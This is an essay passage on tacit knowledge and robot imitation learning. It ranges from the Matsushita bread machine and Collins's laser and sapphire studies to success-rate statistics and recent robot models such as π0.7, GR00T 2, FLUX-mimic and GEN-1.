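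Collins and Ribeiro have a good case because people now have to supply something that the baker used to supply. That is a better test of how much the machine captured than counting rows in the table, since someone could split kneading into ten steps or merge all the decisions into one. The machine's dependence on other people does not by itself count against it, because a master baker also depends on millers and oven repairers. Nonaka and Takeuchi were not entirely wrong, though. Collins accepts that the twist was relational knowledge, which became explicit when Tanaka described it, but he thinks they went wrong in treating everything the baker knew as knowledge of that sort.

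Collins and Ribeiro also point out that the machine had to fit into a "rearranged world" of exact recipes and measuring cups. Collins expected driving to require something similar. He thought cars could drive people to work if satellites could read a responder on every car, human, dog and cat. Driverless cars work without such a scheme, so machines can sometimes take over actions he considered polimorphic with much less rearrangement than he expected.

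### Was it the twist?

The original evidence is weaker than the story suggests. In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay notices that Nonaka and Takeuchi sometimes say the problem with the prototype was that its bread was not tasty, and sometimes that it did not knead the dough correctly. He argues that taste depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and the baking, but not on kneading. If taste was the problem, one of the team's many other changes probably solved it. People often credit their successes to the wrong cause, and Gourlay adds that even scientists do.

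If the problem was kneading, the baker's technique may well have mattered. *Bread machines get a much-kneaded physics makeover* (Dumé, 2019) describes how researchers at the Technical University of Munich simulated an industrial kneader. They found that radial mixing worked better than vertical mixing, and that spiral arms which imitate kneading by hand could make an airy, elastic dough that absorbs water well. Gourlay's distinction may therefore be too sharp, since people who call bread tasty may partly mean that it has a good texture. But this does not show that the twist fixed Matsushita's machine. Testing that would require baking loaves in the same machine with and without the twist, changing nothing else.

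Gourlay's simpler explanation for the engineers' success is that they redesigned the task. British bakeries were already kneading large quantities of dough by machine in the 1940s, although the rest of the process kept many elements of craft. The engineers wanted an appliance that would sell, and they took from the baker only what helped with that. Gourlay compares this to flight, which people achieved by changing the problem after they had failed to mimic birds. In his view, the knowledge needed to make bread in the machine was quite different from the baker's.

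Imitation learning is closer to copying than the bread machine was, because engineers fit the policy to a person's recorded actions. They can still redesign the task to suit the policy, for example by choosing a special gripper or delivering every part in the same orientation. A good result may then come more from the redesign than from the demonstrations. As with the twist, engineers can find out by changing one and keeping the other the same.

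### Four tests of capture

Collins advises that whenever a machine seems to replace a person, we should examine what has happened to each kind of tacit knowledge. Four tests, ordered from least to most strict, make this easier.

The least demanding test of whether a skill has been captured is to make the same product under fixed conditions, with the same chair, paint and starting position. A machine can pass by replaying a recording of the worker's movements, so success is poor evidence of bodily skill. The test mainly checks for relational knowledge, which workers could explain but may not have explained. If nobody has mentioned that a movement needs a twist, or that the paint needs stirring first, the product may come out wrong even under the same conditions.

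A stricter test is whether the machine can cope with varied materials, such as a wetter dough or a board with awkward grain. This tests somatic knowledge, because the machine has to sense the difference and adjust, as skilled workers do by feel. Collins would disagree in the baker's case, because he classes coping with different ingredients and brands as polimorphic. That seems right when the baker has to consider whether customers will like the result, but how much water a flour needs doesn't depend on the society. Experimenters can separate physical adjustment from social judgment by choosing a physical measure of success, such as how far the dough rises.

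Recovering from mishaps is harder still. When the dough tears or a sheet of cardboard slips from the gripper, the machine has to detect the problem and correct it. The demonstrations may not include such a situation, because skilled workers make few mistakes to record. Recovery largely tests somatic knowledge, but it also tests relational knowledge, since workers seldom think to explain how they would handle something that rarely happens.

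The strictest test is whether a machine can judge if the result is acceptable without a person setting the standard for each job. This tests for collective knowledge. A camera that rejects every loaf below a certain height fails because a person chose the height. A machine that passed might accept a lopsided loaf for a family breakfast but reject it for a hotel banquet, without instructions about either.

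These tests are stricter for a machine that is supposed to do the whole job, but it is possible to have one of the abilities without the others. A food critic can judge a loaf without being able to knead one, and a model trained on text and pictures might similarly be better at judging work than at doing it. The bread machine can make the same loaf under fixed conditions if the user follows the recipe. Its users still have to deal with unfamiliar flour and breakdowns, and its designers decided in advance what sort of loaf would be good enough.

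### Reading a success rate

Robotics researchers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that worked. A high rate can still mean frequent failures. Suppose a robot folds a cardboard box every 12 seconds and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. It attempts 300 boxes an hour and fails on about three of them, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. If the failures are independent, its chance of getting through an hour without one is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. To average only one failure a shift, it would need a success rate of about 99.96 per cent.

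How much three failures an hour matter depends on what happens after each one. If the robot can throw away a crushed box and carry on, each failure wastes only a little cardboard. If the line stops until somebody clears it, a person has to stay nearby, and the robot has replaced less of the worker than one would expect from the failure rate. Failures also add up over the steps of a longer job. If a robot has to complete ten steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, it will finish only about 90 per cent of the time unless it can recover from its mistakes.

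Small experiments add another uncertainty. A robot that succeeds in 31 of 40 attempts has an observed rate of 77.5 per cent, but its true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. One standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.775$ and $n = 40$, the range is roughly 62 to 88 per cent. If researchers calculated such a range for every experiment, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true rate.

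A rival robot that succeeded in 35 out of 40 attempts might therefore be no better. Even a robot that succeeded in all 40 could have a true failure rate of about 7 per cent, which would mean 21 spoiled boxes an hour. Researchers would need to see about 300 attempts without a failure to be reasonably confident that a robot succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time.

These calculations hold only if the attempts are independent and the conditions are the ones we care about. Forty attempts with one type of box in one position are evidence only about fixed conditions, however many succeed, so we need attempts with different boxes to learn about varied materials. We also need to know whether anyone stepped in when the robot got stuck, and who decided which boxes counted as properly folded. If a researcher decided, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the robot can recognize good work.

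### Performance and knowledge

Some philosophers would object that a machine could pass all these tests without knowing anything. Mondaca argues that a baker's skill depends on familiarity with the surroundings. The baker represents them in ways that guide the work, perhaps by seeing a dough as ready to shape. The bread machine has no such representations, so she concludes that the same kind of tacit knowledge cannot guide its behaviour.

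Collins denies that machines know things, on the grounds that they do not share our social life, and he says the same of animals. In his view, animals do not keep secrets or share in a society's collective knowledge. He writes that cats hunt "in the way that a river flows". Animals never interpret anything, he argues, so they never face the problem of how to apply a rule.

We can find out how much of a skill a machine has captured without deciding whether machines know things. Collins, Mondaca and an engineer willing to say that robots know things could watch the same machine and agree about which loaves came out well and what the people around it had to do. If the baker's familiarity with the surroundings is essential to the work, a machine without it should do worse than the baker when the flour changes or the dough tears. If the machine does just as well, either it has something that serves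 the same purpose or the work did not require that familiarity. The three observers could accept that result and still disagree about whether to call what the machine has knowledge.

When we say that a baker knows how to make bread, we assume that she could also make rolls or work in an unfamiliar kitchen. A machine's success with one kind of loaf does not justify the same assumption, so experimenters have to test the machine on rolls and in unfamiliar kitchens too.

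## Knowledge that workers could put into words but do not

Relational tacit knowledge should be the easiest of Collins's three kinds for a machine to acquire, because somebody could state it, though often nobody does. Recording people at work might still capture it, since a camera records what workers do even if nobody describes it.

### Building a laser from written instructions

Collins first met the problem among physicists. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Such lasers need an even electrical discharge through the gas, but the discharge tends to collapse into an arc unless the pressure is very low. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. It announced the device in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years.

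In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge, because its laser either worked or did not. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who worked there. Yet someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

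Scientists deliberately left details out of some early articles. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article should contain enough to prove that its authors had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American team that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins, quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, says that scientists who relied only on papers failed, even when the papers included machining instructions and part numbers.

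The electrodes caused particular trouble. One laboratory passed on the equations for their curved shape, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

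Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, calls misunderstandings of this sort "mismatched salience". Countless things might matter in a difficult experiment, and the expert and the learner pay attention to different ones. The expert does not realise that the learner needs to be told something, and the learner does not know what to ask. Collins says that they can solve the problem by watching each other work.

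His example is a measurement on sapphire crystals. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that a sapphire crystal could have a quality factor of up to 400 million, meaning that its vibrations die away extremely slowly. Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. A group in Glasgow passed 100 million in June 1999, after three visits of a week each between the two laboratories over about a year.

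The Glasgow physicists learned from watching a Russian visitor to hang the crystal from a much shorter thread and to save time by accepting a poorer vacuum in trial runs. A published diagram had shown a short thread, but readers could easily take the drawing as schematic. The Russians had written that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they could not put the right amount into words. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

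The Glasgow group watched the Russian visitor, and the visitor also watched them and suggested small changes that improved the results. An ordinary recording carries information only from the worker to the robot, so the worker does not see what the robot learns from the recorded movements.

### Measuring what experts leave out

Researchers have tried to measure how much experts omit by using cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for studying how people do complex tasks. According to *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*, these methods are used particularly to identify decisions that an observer cannot see. In medicine, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that experts who explain a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70 per cent of the decisions needed to complete it. In an assessment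 of surgical teaching, surgeons prompted with this kind of analysis described on average 22 per cent more steps than those who taught unprompted.

The second figure implies that unprompted teaching left out about 18 per cent of the steps that prompting revealed. Experts therefore seem to be much better at listing what they do than at saying how they decide, though the two figures come from different studies. Both may be underestimates, because counting omissions requires a complete list of what there was to say, and a list compiled by questioning experts will lack anything that no expert mentions.

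Learners benefit when someone fills these gaps. The same review cites a meta-analysis of instruction based on cognitive task analysis, which found an effect size of 0.871 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught this way would do better than about 81 per cent of the comparison group. We would expect this benefit if much of the missing knowledge is relational. But experts may also give wrong answers, as Polanyi's cyclist might if asked how he balances.

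### What a demonstration adds

A worker can skip a step without noticing when explaining a job, but usually has to carry it out when demonstrating the job, or the job goes wrong. If a glazier always wipes the frame before applying sealant, a recording of his work will show the wipe, even if he would never think to list it in instructions.

A demonstration can pass on something that the demonstrator does not know. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's recollection that early builders of the TEA laser copied designs in which one electrical lead was short. They did not necessarily know that the lead's inductance, its tendency to oppose changes in current, was important. Thornton objects that this can hardly be tacit knowledge if nobody knew it. He may be right that the term does not apply, but the copied lasers still worked. A robot could benefit in the same way from copying habits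 that a worker has not noticed.

The disadvantage is that a robot may copy useless habits too. If the glazier also taps the tin of sealant twice before opening it, behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the taps as well as the wipe. Someone could tell from the recordings that the taps were unnecessary only if some of the recorded jobs were done without them and turned out equally well.

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes a small test of how much a demonstration helps a robot unscrew a bottle cap and leave the bottle standing securely. A model trained on images and text controlled the robot, and the researchers added the demonstration to the model's input without retraining the model. The robot failed all three attempts with no demonstration, succeeded in two out of three when the model had a video of a robot doing the task, and succeeded in all three when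 the model also had the recorded positions and commands. With so few attempts, these results are only suggestive. The Wilson interval is about 44 to 100 per cent for three successes out of three, and 0 to about 56 per cent for three failures.

The same system also had to remove a plug and push it firmly back into its socket. It failed all nine attempts, three with each kind of input, so neither the video nor the commands supplied what the robot lacked for that task.

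### Putting in a battery

Manuals often explain a job with a diagram, which leaves out even more than a spoken explanation. These diagrams show the main stages of the job but give few measurements. People can follow them because they already know a good deal about how objects behave when pushed or tilted. Doan's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *What needs to be learned in robot learning?* (2026), investigated what a robot would need besides the diagram to insert a cylindrical battery.

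Doan first used a model trained on images and text to extract from the diagram the layout of the parts and how they should touch. A second program then worked out dimensions and positions that fitted together geometrically. These steps produced an accurate three-dimensional simulation with a series of intermediate goals, so the diagram had conveyed quite a lot about where things should go.

It conveyed much less about how to get them there. When Doan designed a control strategy by hand and ran it on a physical robot, some important details turned out to be missing. They included what the thesis calls "tricks", movements that use the physical properties of the task. The robot performs these movements open-loop, without using its sensors to correct them along the way. They were more robust than simple closed-loop methods, in which the robot keeps measuring and correcting its position.

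A robot could do better by checking less, much as people straighten a pile of paper by knocking its edge against a desk. The desk lines up the sheets, so nobody has to measure how crooked each one is. Most people could explain this if asked, but few would think to put it in a manual.

Doan also investigated whether robots could discover such behaviour through reinforcement learning or imitation learning. Reinforcement learning can in principle find a trick that nobody has thought of, if the robot has enough attempts and the scoring rewards success. In imitation learning, the demonstrators generally have to use the trick themselves, and someone who would knock the paper against the desk with their own hands may not think to do so when controlling a robot arm with a joystick.

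Doan's tricks emerged when the strategy was tried on real hardware. This suggests that questioning can uncover only so much, because an interviewer cannot ask about a difficulty that nobody has run into yet. Engineers may find more of the missing knowledge by letting a robot fail and then asking a skilled worker what it did wrong.

### What the worker did, but not why

Recordings capture steps best, but the medical figures suggest that the omissions in experts' explanations are mostly decisions. Like the video of the joiner's crooked door, a recording seldom shows which other options the worker considered or what would have changed their choice.

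Things that workers deliberately avoid are especially hard to learn from a recording. An electrician putting up a kitchen shelf does not drill directly above a socket, because a cable may run up the wall there. The video shows only the holes drilled elsewhere, and behaviour cloning does not distinguish a place that would have been dangerous from one the electrician had no reason to use. A policy might pick up the pattern from recordings of enough walls, but the electrician could explain it in one sentence.

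A recording of a successful attempt may also hide how hard the task was. The Glasgow physicists said that, above all, they learned patience from their Russian visitor. They used to accept a result if they got the same answer several times in a morning, whereas he would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Someone who watched only his final measurement would not have learned this. Collins recommends that scientists publish how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it usually takes now. A similar note could help a robot, which otherwise has no basis for deciding whether to keep adjusting after ten failed attempts or stop and call for help.

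Engineers could recover some of this information by playing the recording back to the worker and asking about each choice. The video would show steps that the worker forgot to mention, and the answers would give the reasons. The policy would then have to use these answers, which basic behaviour cloning cannot do.

### Demonstrators do not know what the robot needs

Even a worker who is keen to help may give demonstrations that seem clear to them but that a robot cannot learn from. People can see and feel things that the robot cannot, and they correct small errors without thinking. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, studied this problem at King's College London, first in simulation and then with people.

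For the simulation, they wrote scripts that produced only successful demonstrations of grasping an object and inserting a peg. In one version, the path, the angle of the gripper and the timing stayed consistent across demonstrations. In each of the others, the researchers varied only one of these. They trained policies on sets of 30 demonstrations and tested each policy ten times. The table gives the average success rates over four policies.

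| Demonstrations | Grasping | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Varied path | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Varied gripper angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Varied timing | 2.5% | 0.0% |

On average, variation reduced the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points. Anyone who checked only whether each demonstration worked would have judged all these datasets equally good.

Sun and colleagues then recruited 20 people who knew nothing about robotics and randomly assigned them to two groups of ten. Everyone wore a headset and moved real objects by hand while lining up their fingertips with a virtual gripper. During 90 practice demonstrations, one group saw a corridor marking the best path, a sign showing whether the gripper was at a suitable angle, and a bar that turned red if they moved too fast. The other group practiced the same amount without this guidance. The researchers then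 removed the guidance, collected 30 new demonstrations of each task from every participant, and trained a separate policy on each set.

The guided group had become much better teachers. On the block they had practised with, their robots' average success rate rose from 14 to 75 per cent, while the other group's went from 17 to 15 per cent. On a cube that the guided training had not covered, the guided group's robots improved from 22 to 91 per cent, compared with 22 to 25 per cent for the other group's. On a third task, putting two objects into a bowl in the right order, the guided group's robots succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts and the other group's in none.

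The participants came back about two months later and did new tasks without refresher training. When the robot had to reach round an obstacle, it succeeded in 48.5 per cent of attempts after learning from the guided group and 24.5 per cent after learning from the other group. With five kinds of fruit, the averages were 84.6 and 45.6 per cent. The guided group had evidently learned something about teaching robots that applied beyond the one block.

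Ninety practice demonstrations without guidance made almost no difference. Participants could see that they had completed the task, but they got no information about which features of their movements affected the robot's learning. This is mismatched salience in the other direction, because the teacher lacks knowledge about the learner. Much of that knowledge is easy to state: the teacher should take a similar path each time, hold the object at the same angle and keep a steady pace. The study did not test whether telling people this would have been enough. If it were, the missing knowledge would be relational. If people also needed practice to move that way, part of the improvement would be bodily skill.

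The benefit of consistency may depend on the conditions. Sun and colleagues tested one type of policy on one robot doing simple tabletop tasks, with only 30 demonstrations per task or route. A larger dataset might make variation less harmful, or even useful. In skilled trades, some variation is deliberate, as when a joiner planes in a different direction because the grain has changed. Training her to move the same way every time could remove the variation the robot should learn. The obstacle task is somewhat reassuring, because the robots used routes on both sides of the obstacle and the guided group's robots did better on each. But the researchers had told participants which side to use for each demonstration, so the task did not test whether people would keep variations they had good reason to make.

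### When workers would rather not share

In the cases so far, knowledge goes unsaid by accident, but people sometimes keep it secret on purpose. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks secrets deserve more attention because they reveal ambiguities in the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge.

Collins found that almost all the laser builders said visitors were welcome to look around, but some answered questions without volunteering anything. They could therefore hold back important details that visitors did not know to ask about. One said he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and get ahead. The British laboratory with the most secure position helped others most.

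Manual workers may have stronger reasons to hold back if they expect a robot to take their jobs. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), first published by openDemocracy, is based partly on interviews with 20 workers at two garment factories near Delhi. For two weeks in March and April, the factories had their staff wear head cameras from a start-up that collects footage for training robots. Some managers said that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders. Others said that the footage was for training, without saying whom or what it would train.

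Some workers suspected the footage was for AI. They stopped wearing the cameras, or kept taking them off and putting them back on to make the footage useless. A manager at one factory said nobody wore a camera for a full eight-hour shift. One tailor said he would have preferred not to wear one if he had known it was for training a robot. But workers also complained of heat and headaches, and the cameras recorded their conversations. The start-up offered factory owners reports on how long staff were idle and when they gathered to talk, and that alone would be reason to object to the cameras.

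Other workers have accepted the cameras. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) reports that a company paid people at a market in the city to record their work. Several said they had heard that robots might eventually do that work, and a tailor who owned a shop was among the first to agree. Reporters from the news agency AFP, whose story appeared in Dawn, saw eight people wearing head cameras or smart glasses at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. The threat of replacement does not always make people refuse, at least when they are paid and told roughly what the footage is for.

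None of this is evidence that workers hid their methods. The Delhi workers withheld footage, which leaves gaps that a buyer can see. If a tailor kept the camera on but hid a shortcut by sewing a seam the slow way, the recording would look complete, and a robot trained on it would learn the slow way. Researchers could look for this by comparing the speed and quality of the same people's work with and without a camera, but a tailor who works more slowly on film may be guarding a method or may have a headache from the camera.

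## Bodily skill in movement

A tailor willing to share everything she knows still could not explain how her fingers keep two layers of cloth level as they pass under the needle. Collins would call this somatic knowledge and would expect machines to be able to acquire it. That expectation is easiest to test on jobs where a camera can record most of what matters, such as whether a sleeve lies flat or a cable has gone into its clip.

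### How a policy learns coordination

Polanyi pointed out that a learner who has mastered each movement in a skill still has to find the knack of combining them. A policy does not face quite this problem, because it never learns the movements separately. Each time step of a recording holds the position of every joint, so the recording already contains the demonstrator's coordination.

Suppose people demonstrate carrying a tray 40 centimetres wide. In half of the recordings, the left hand starts at the end of a bench and the right hand 40 centimetres along it. In the other half, both hands start 10 centimetres further along. A program that learned and chose each hand's position independently would put the left hand at 0 or 10 centimetres and the right hand at 40 or 50. Half of its choices would put the hands 30 or 50 centimetres apart, and it would fumble the tray. A policy that generates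 both positions together can learn to keep them 40 centimetres apart, even if nobody specifies the tray's width or that it matters.

Policies learn to link movement to sight in a similar way. When a piece of foam droops, the demonstrator turns a wrist to compensate. For each recorded pair of observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, training changes the network's weights $\theta$ by a small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

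Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the weights that would most increase the probability of what the person did. The size of the step is set by $\eta$. One step makes hardly any difference, but after many thousands the policy turns the wrist when its input shows a droop. Because a network's output usually varies smoothly with its input, the policy may also turn the wrist about half as far for half the droop, even if no recording contains that case.

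### The same job with a different body

Copying gets harder when the learner has a different embodiment. Take an arm whose upper and lower segments have lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, with the elbow bent by an angle $q$ from straight. The distance from shoulder to hand is

$$d = \sqrt{l_1^2 + l_2^2 + 2\,l_1 l_2 \cos q}$$

An arm with two 30-centimetre segments reaches about 42 centimetres when the elbow is at a right angle, and one with two 40-centimetre segments reaches about 57. If the longer arm copied the shorter one's joint angles, it would overshoot the shorter arm's target by about 14 centimetres.

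Engineers can avoid this by copying the hand's position and letting the robot's controller work out the joint angles. This method assumes that the same hand position suits both the person and the robot. A gripper with two stiff jaws may have to approach a shirt from a direction that no person would choose, in which case only what happens to the shirt is worth copying.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model seems able to adapt a skill to a different robot to some extent. The company had collected most of its laundry recordings on small, light robots with two arms. Ai and colleagues then had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are bigger, heavier industrial machines for which they had no laundry recordings. People operating the small robot often tilt its gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead moved the gripper straight down onto the cloth,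 which suited the way those arms were placed.

In the recordings for another task, the small robot held a bag open with one arm and put a shirt inside with the other. When π0.7 had to do this with a single UR5e arm, it used the arm's longer reach to pick up the shirt and place it in the bag. Physical Intelligence's earlier models handled small differences between robot bodies, but π0.7 did much better than they did on this task, where the bodies differed most.

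The policy had learned from UR5e arms doing other jobs, and it probably combined how those arms usually pick things up with what it had learned about shirts from the small robots. It was not repeating a demonstrator's movements in either case. It did even better when a separate model supplied pictures of how the shirt should look next.

Ai and colleagues also compared π0.7 with ten human operators, all in the top 2 per cent for teleoperation experience, with an average of 375 hours. The operators knew the small robot well but had never tried to fold a shirt with the UR5e pair. They succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts, and π0.7 succeeded in 80 per cent. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished shirts, the operators scored 90.9 per cent and π0.7 scored 85.6 per cent.

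This is a fair test of how well a person and a policy can transfer a skill to an unfamiliar body on their first attempts, but not of how well they can fold. The operators were controlling a heavy robot remotely, and Ai and colleagues found the UR5e harder to operate and less suited to precise grasps. Someone who folds shirts in a shop would hardly fail with one shirt in five, and the operators would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice.

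π0.7 can do a wide range of other jobs without extra training for each. It matched specialised policies, which the company had refined by reinforcement learning, at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and it worked faster than they did on boxes and on mixed laundry. It also came close to specialised policies at slicing a courgette, peeling vegetables and turning a shirt inside out. It could sometimes do short jobs that Physical Intelligence had never recorded, such as scooping rice into a cooker or pressing down the plunger of a French press.

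### Learning from people's hands

Human bodies differ from robots' bodies even more than robots' bodies differ from one another, but a world action model can still learn from video of people. A video of someone folding a towel shows how towels bend and slide, whatever kind of hand holds them.

Experiments by the chip company NVIDIA suggest that training robots on videos of people improves their performance. In June 2025 its GR00T N1.5 model, controlling a humanoid robot, succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 15 per cent of attempts. After further training that included videos of people handling those objects, it succeeded in 55 per cent. For the model two versions later, NVIDIA (2026) reported that increasing the human video used in training from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average rate of task completion.

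NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a world action model, in November 2026. According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu, its training data included about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a controlled comparison on 72 tasks with real robots, the average progress score rose from 50 to 70 per cent as the amount of human video increased. Progress scores include partly completed tasks, so the success rates may have been lower.

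GR00T 2 also learned some whole tasks from people. It lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted the paper in 65 per cent of attempts, after training on only human demonstrations of that task. It also used a robot arm to assemble a toy truck in 60 per cent of attempts, after training on demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. These rates are modest, but the model was trained without recordings of the robot itself, or of any other robot under remote control, doing either task.

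The model still needs some recordings of the robot's own movements, which can come from other activities. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* puts this at as little as 30 minutes of varied "play" with the new robot. Google DeepMind (2026) cites a few hours for adapting one of its vision-language-action models to a completely new body.

If these figures are roughly right, only a small part of what a robot needs to know is specific to its body, and it can learn that part quickly. This fits awkwardly with the word "somatic", because Collins defines somatic knowledge by the human body and brain. Much of the difficulty of folding a shirt comes from how cloth behaves, which is the same for every body, so people with very different hands and robots all have to learn it.

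NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), on the company's blog, reports that it completed 40 of them (80 per cent) at least once with no demonstrations. Its average success rate was 71 per cent with one demonstration per task and 95 per cent with five. 易 gives the average with no demonstrations as 40 per cent. Both figures could be right, though they are easy to confuse. If the robot had a 40 per cent chance of success on every attempt, it would complete about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts at each.

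Five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data, and adapting the model to them took about half an hour on one graphics card. Nobody could learn to assemble small parts from scratch in three minutes, and GR00T 2 probably didn't either. More plausibly, it could already make most of the necessary movements, and the demonstrations worked more like an instruction than an apprenticeship, narrowing down which movements the researchers wanted and where.

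### Four jobs from a car factory

For *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) watched people work in car factories to find tasks closer to most manual workers' jobs than handling shirts and toy trucks. The team, from BMW and the company mimic robotics, identified about 40 operations that people did by hand and ruled out some that their robots could not reach, lift or handle. They then recorded 296 hours of work on 31 tasks, about a quarter of it from people wearing gloves with cameras at the wrist and the rest from teleoperation.

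The robot policy FLUX-mimic is a world action model built on a network already trained on millions of hours of general video and on the factory recordings. A smaller network generates the robot's movements from the larger network's prediction of how the scene will develop. To save time, it uses the result of the first step of video generation instead of waiting for the finished video.

Chisari and colleagues compared FLUX-mimic with π0.5, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, after training π0.5 further on the same tasks. They also compared FLUX-mimic with a much simpler policy that they trained separately for each task. The table shows the results for a two-armed robot with dexterous hands.

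| Task | FLUX-mimic | Single-task policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a control unit on a bracket | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Inserting a control unit into a fixture | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Placing soft foam parts in slots | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| Clipping a cable to a door panel | 61% | 56% | 6% |

Each policy attempted the cable task 18 times and every other task 20 times. FLUX-mimic clipped the cable 11 times and the single-task policy 10 times. The gaps on the other tasks are much larger, although 17 successes in 20 attempts could still come from a true success rate anywhere between about 64 and 95 per cent.

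A success rate can hide how close a policy came to finishing a task. On the bracket task, π0.5 put the metal piece in place and picked up the control unit but could not insert the unit precisely enough, so it scored zero. On a second robot, which had two-fingered grippers, π0.5 succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts at each of the two control-unit tasks. FLUX-mimic scored 50 and 70 per cent, so their averages were equal. Chisari and colleagues suggest that π0.5 did better on this robot because most of the robots in its earlier training also had grippers. FLUX-mimic's advantage on the first robot may therefore have depended partly on that robot's hands.

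They also varied the amount of training data for the foam task. With one hour of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 45 per cent of 40 attempts, compared with 7.5 per cent for the single-task policy and 2.5 per cent for π0.5. FLUX-mimic's success rate rose to 77.5 per cent with two hours and 95 per cent with eight. With the full 32 hours, it was 92.5 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for π0.5 and 70 per cent for the single-task policy. FLUX-mimic failed only one more time with 32 hours than with eight, so it had probably stopped improving.

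The two-hour figure counts only the demonstrations that Chisari and colleagues used to teach FLUX-mimic its movements. Its video network had already trained on their whole collection of factory recordings, which included many of the foam task. The result is still useful to a factory, since a worker wearing cameras can supply video without stopping to operate a robot. Most of the information the policy needed to handle foam was evidently visible in the video, and only a smaller part required recorded commands.

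Another of their experiments supports this. They trained two versions of the policy from the same video network, one to predict both video and movements and the other to predict movements alone. The version that predicted both succeeded in all 20 attempts at the foam task, and the other in 13. Continuing to learn how foam behaves helps a policy learn to handle it.

### Ninety-nine per cent

A factory would not accept a worker who failed to clip in 40 per cent of cables. The company Generalist says its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, averaged a 99 per cent success rate on several simple tasks. Its previous model averaged 64 per cent on the same tasks, and a version with no pretraining averaged 19 per cent.

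GEN-1 depends even more on human movement than GR00T 2 does. Generalist pretrained the model on recordings of people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data. The company's dataset now holds more than half a million hours. The model then needed about an hour of robot data per task to adapt to both the job and the robot's body. The company also says it shipped thousands of robot hands around the world to gather data on different activities. If the people in the recordings were using those hands, their movements were already closer to a robot's than the bare-hand movements in ordinary video would be.

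The 99 per cent average seems to cover only three tasks. Generalist gives individual success rates for servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, and the reported averages for the two weaker models exactly equal the means of their rates on those three tasks.

| Task | GEN-1 | Previous model | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
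| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |

The company also filmed long runs in which nobody intervened. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, serviced more than 200 vacuum cleaners and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. If all the block-packing attempts succeeded, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2 per cent. A robot with a 99 per cent success rate would have only about a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 attempts without a failure. But the runs may include failures that nobody needed to clear up.

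Generalist calls this "mastery", which it defines as a combination of reliability, speed and the ability to improvise when something unexpected happens. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, timed from when the robot touches the box to fold it. It can work faster than its demonstrators did, partly because it learns from its own attempts too. In the company's example of improvisation, a robot was sorting car parts when a washer was knocked out of position in its gripper. In different attempts, the robot put the washer down and picked it up again, pushed it partly into a slot to change its grip, or used its other hand.

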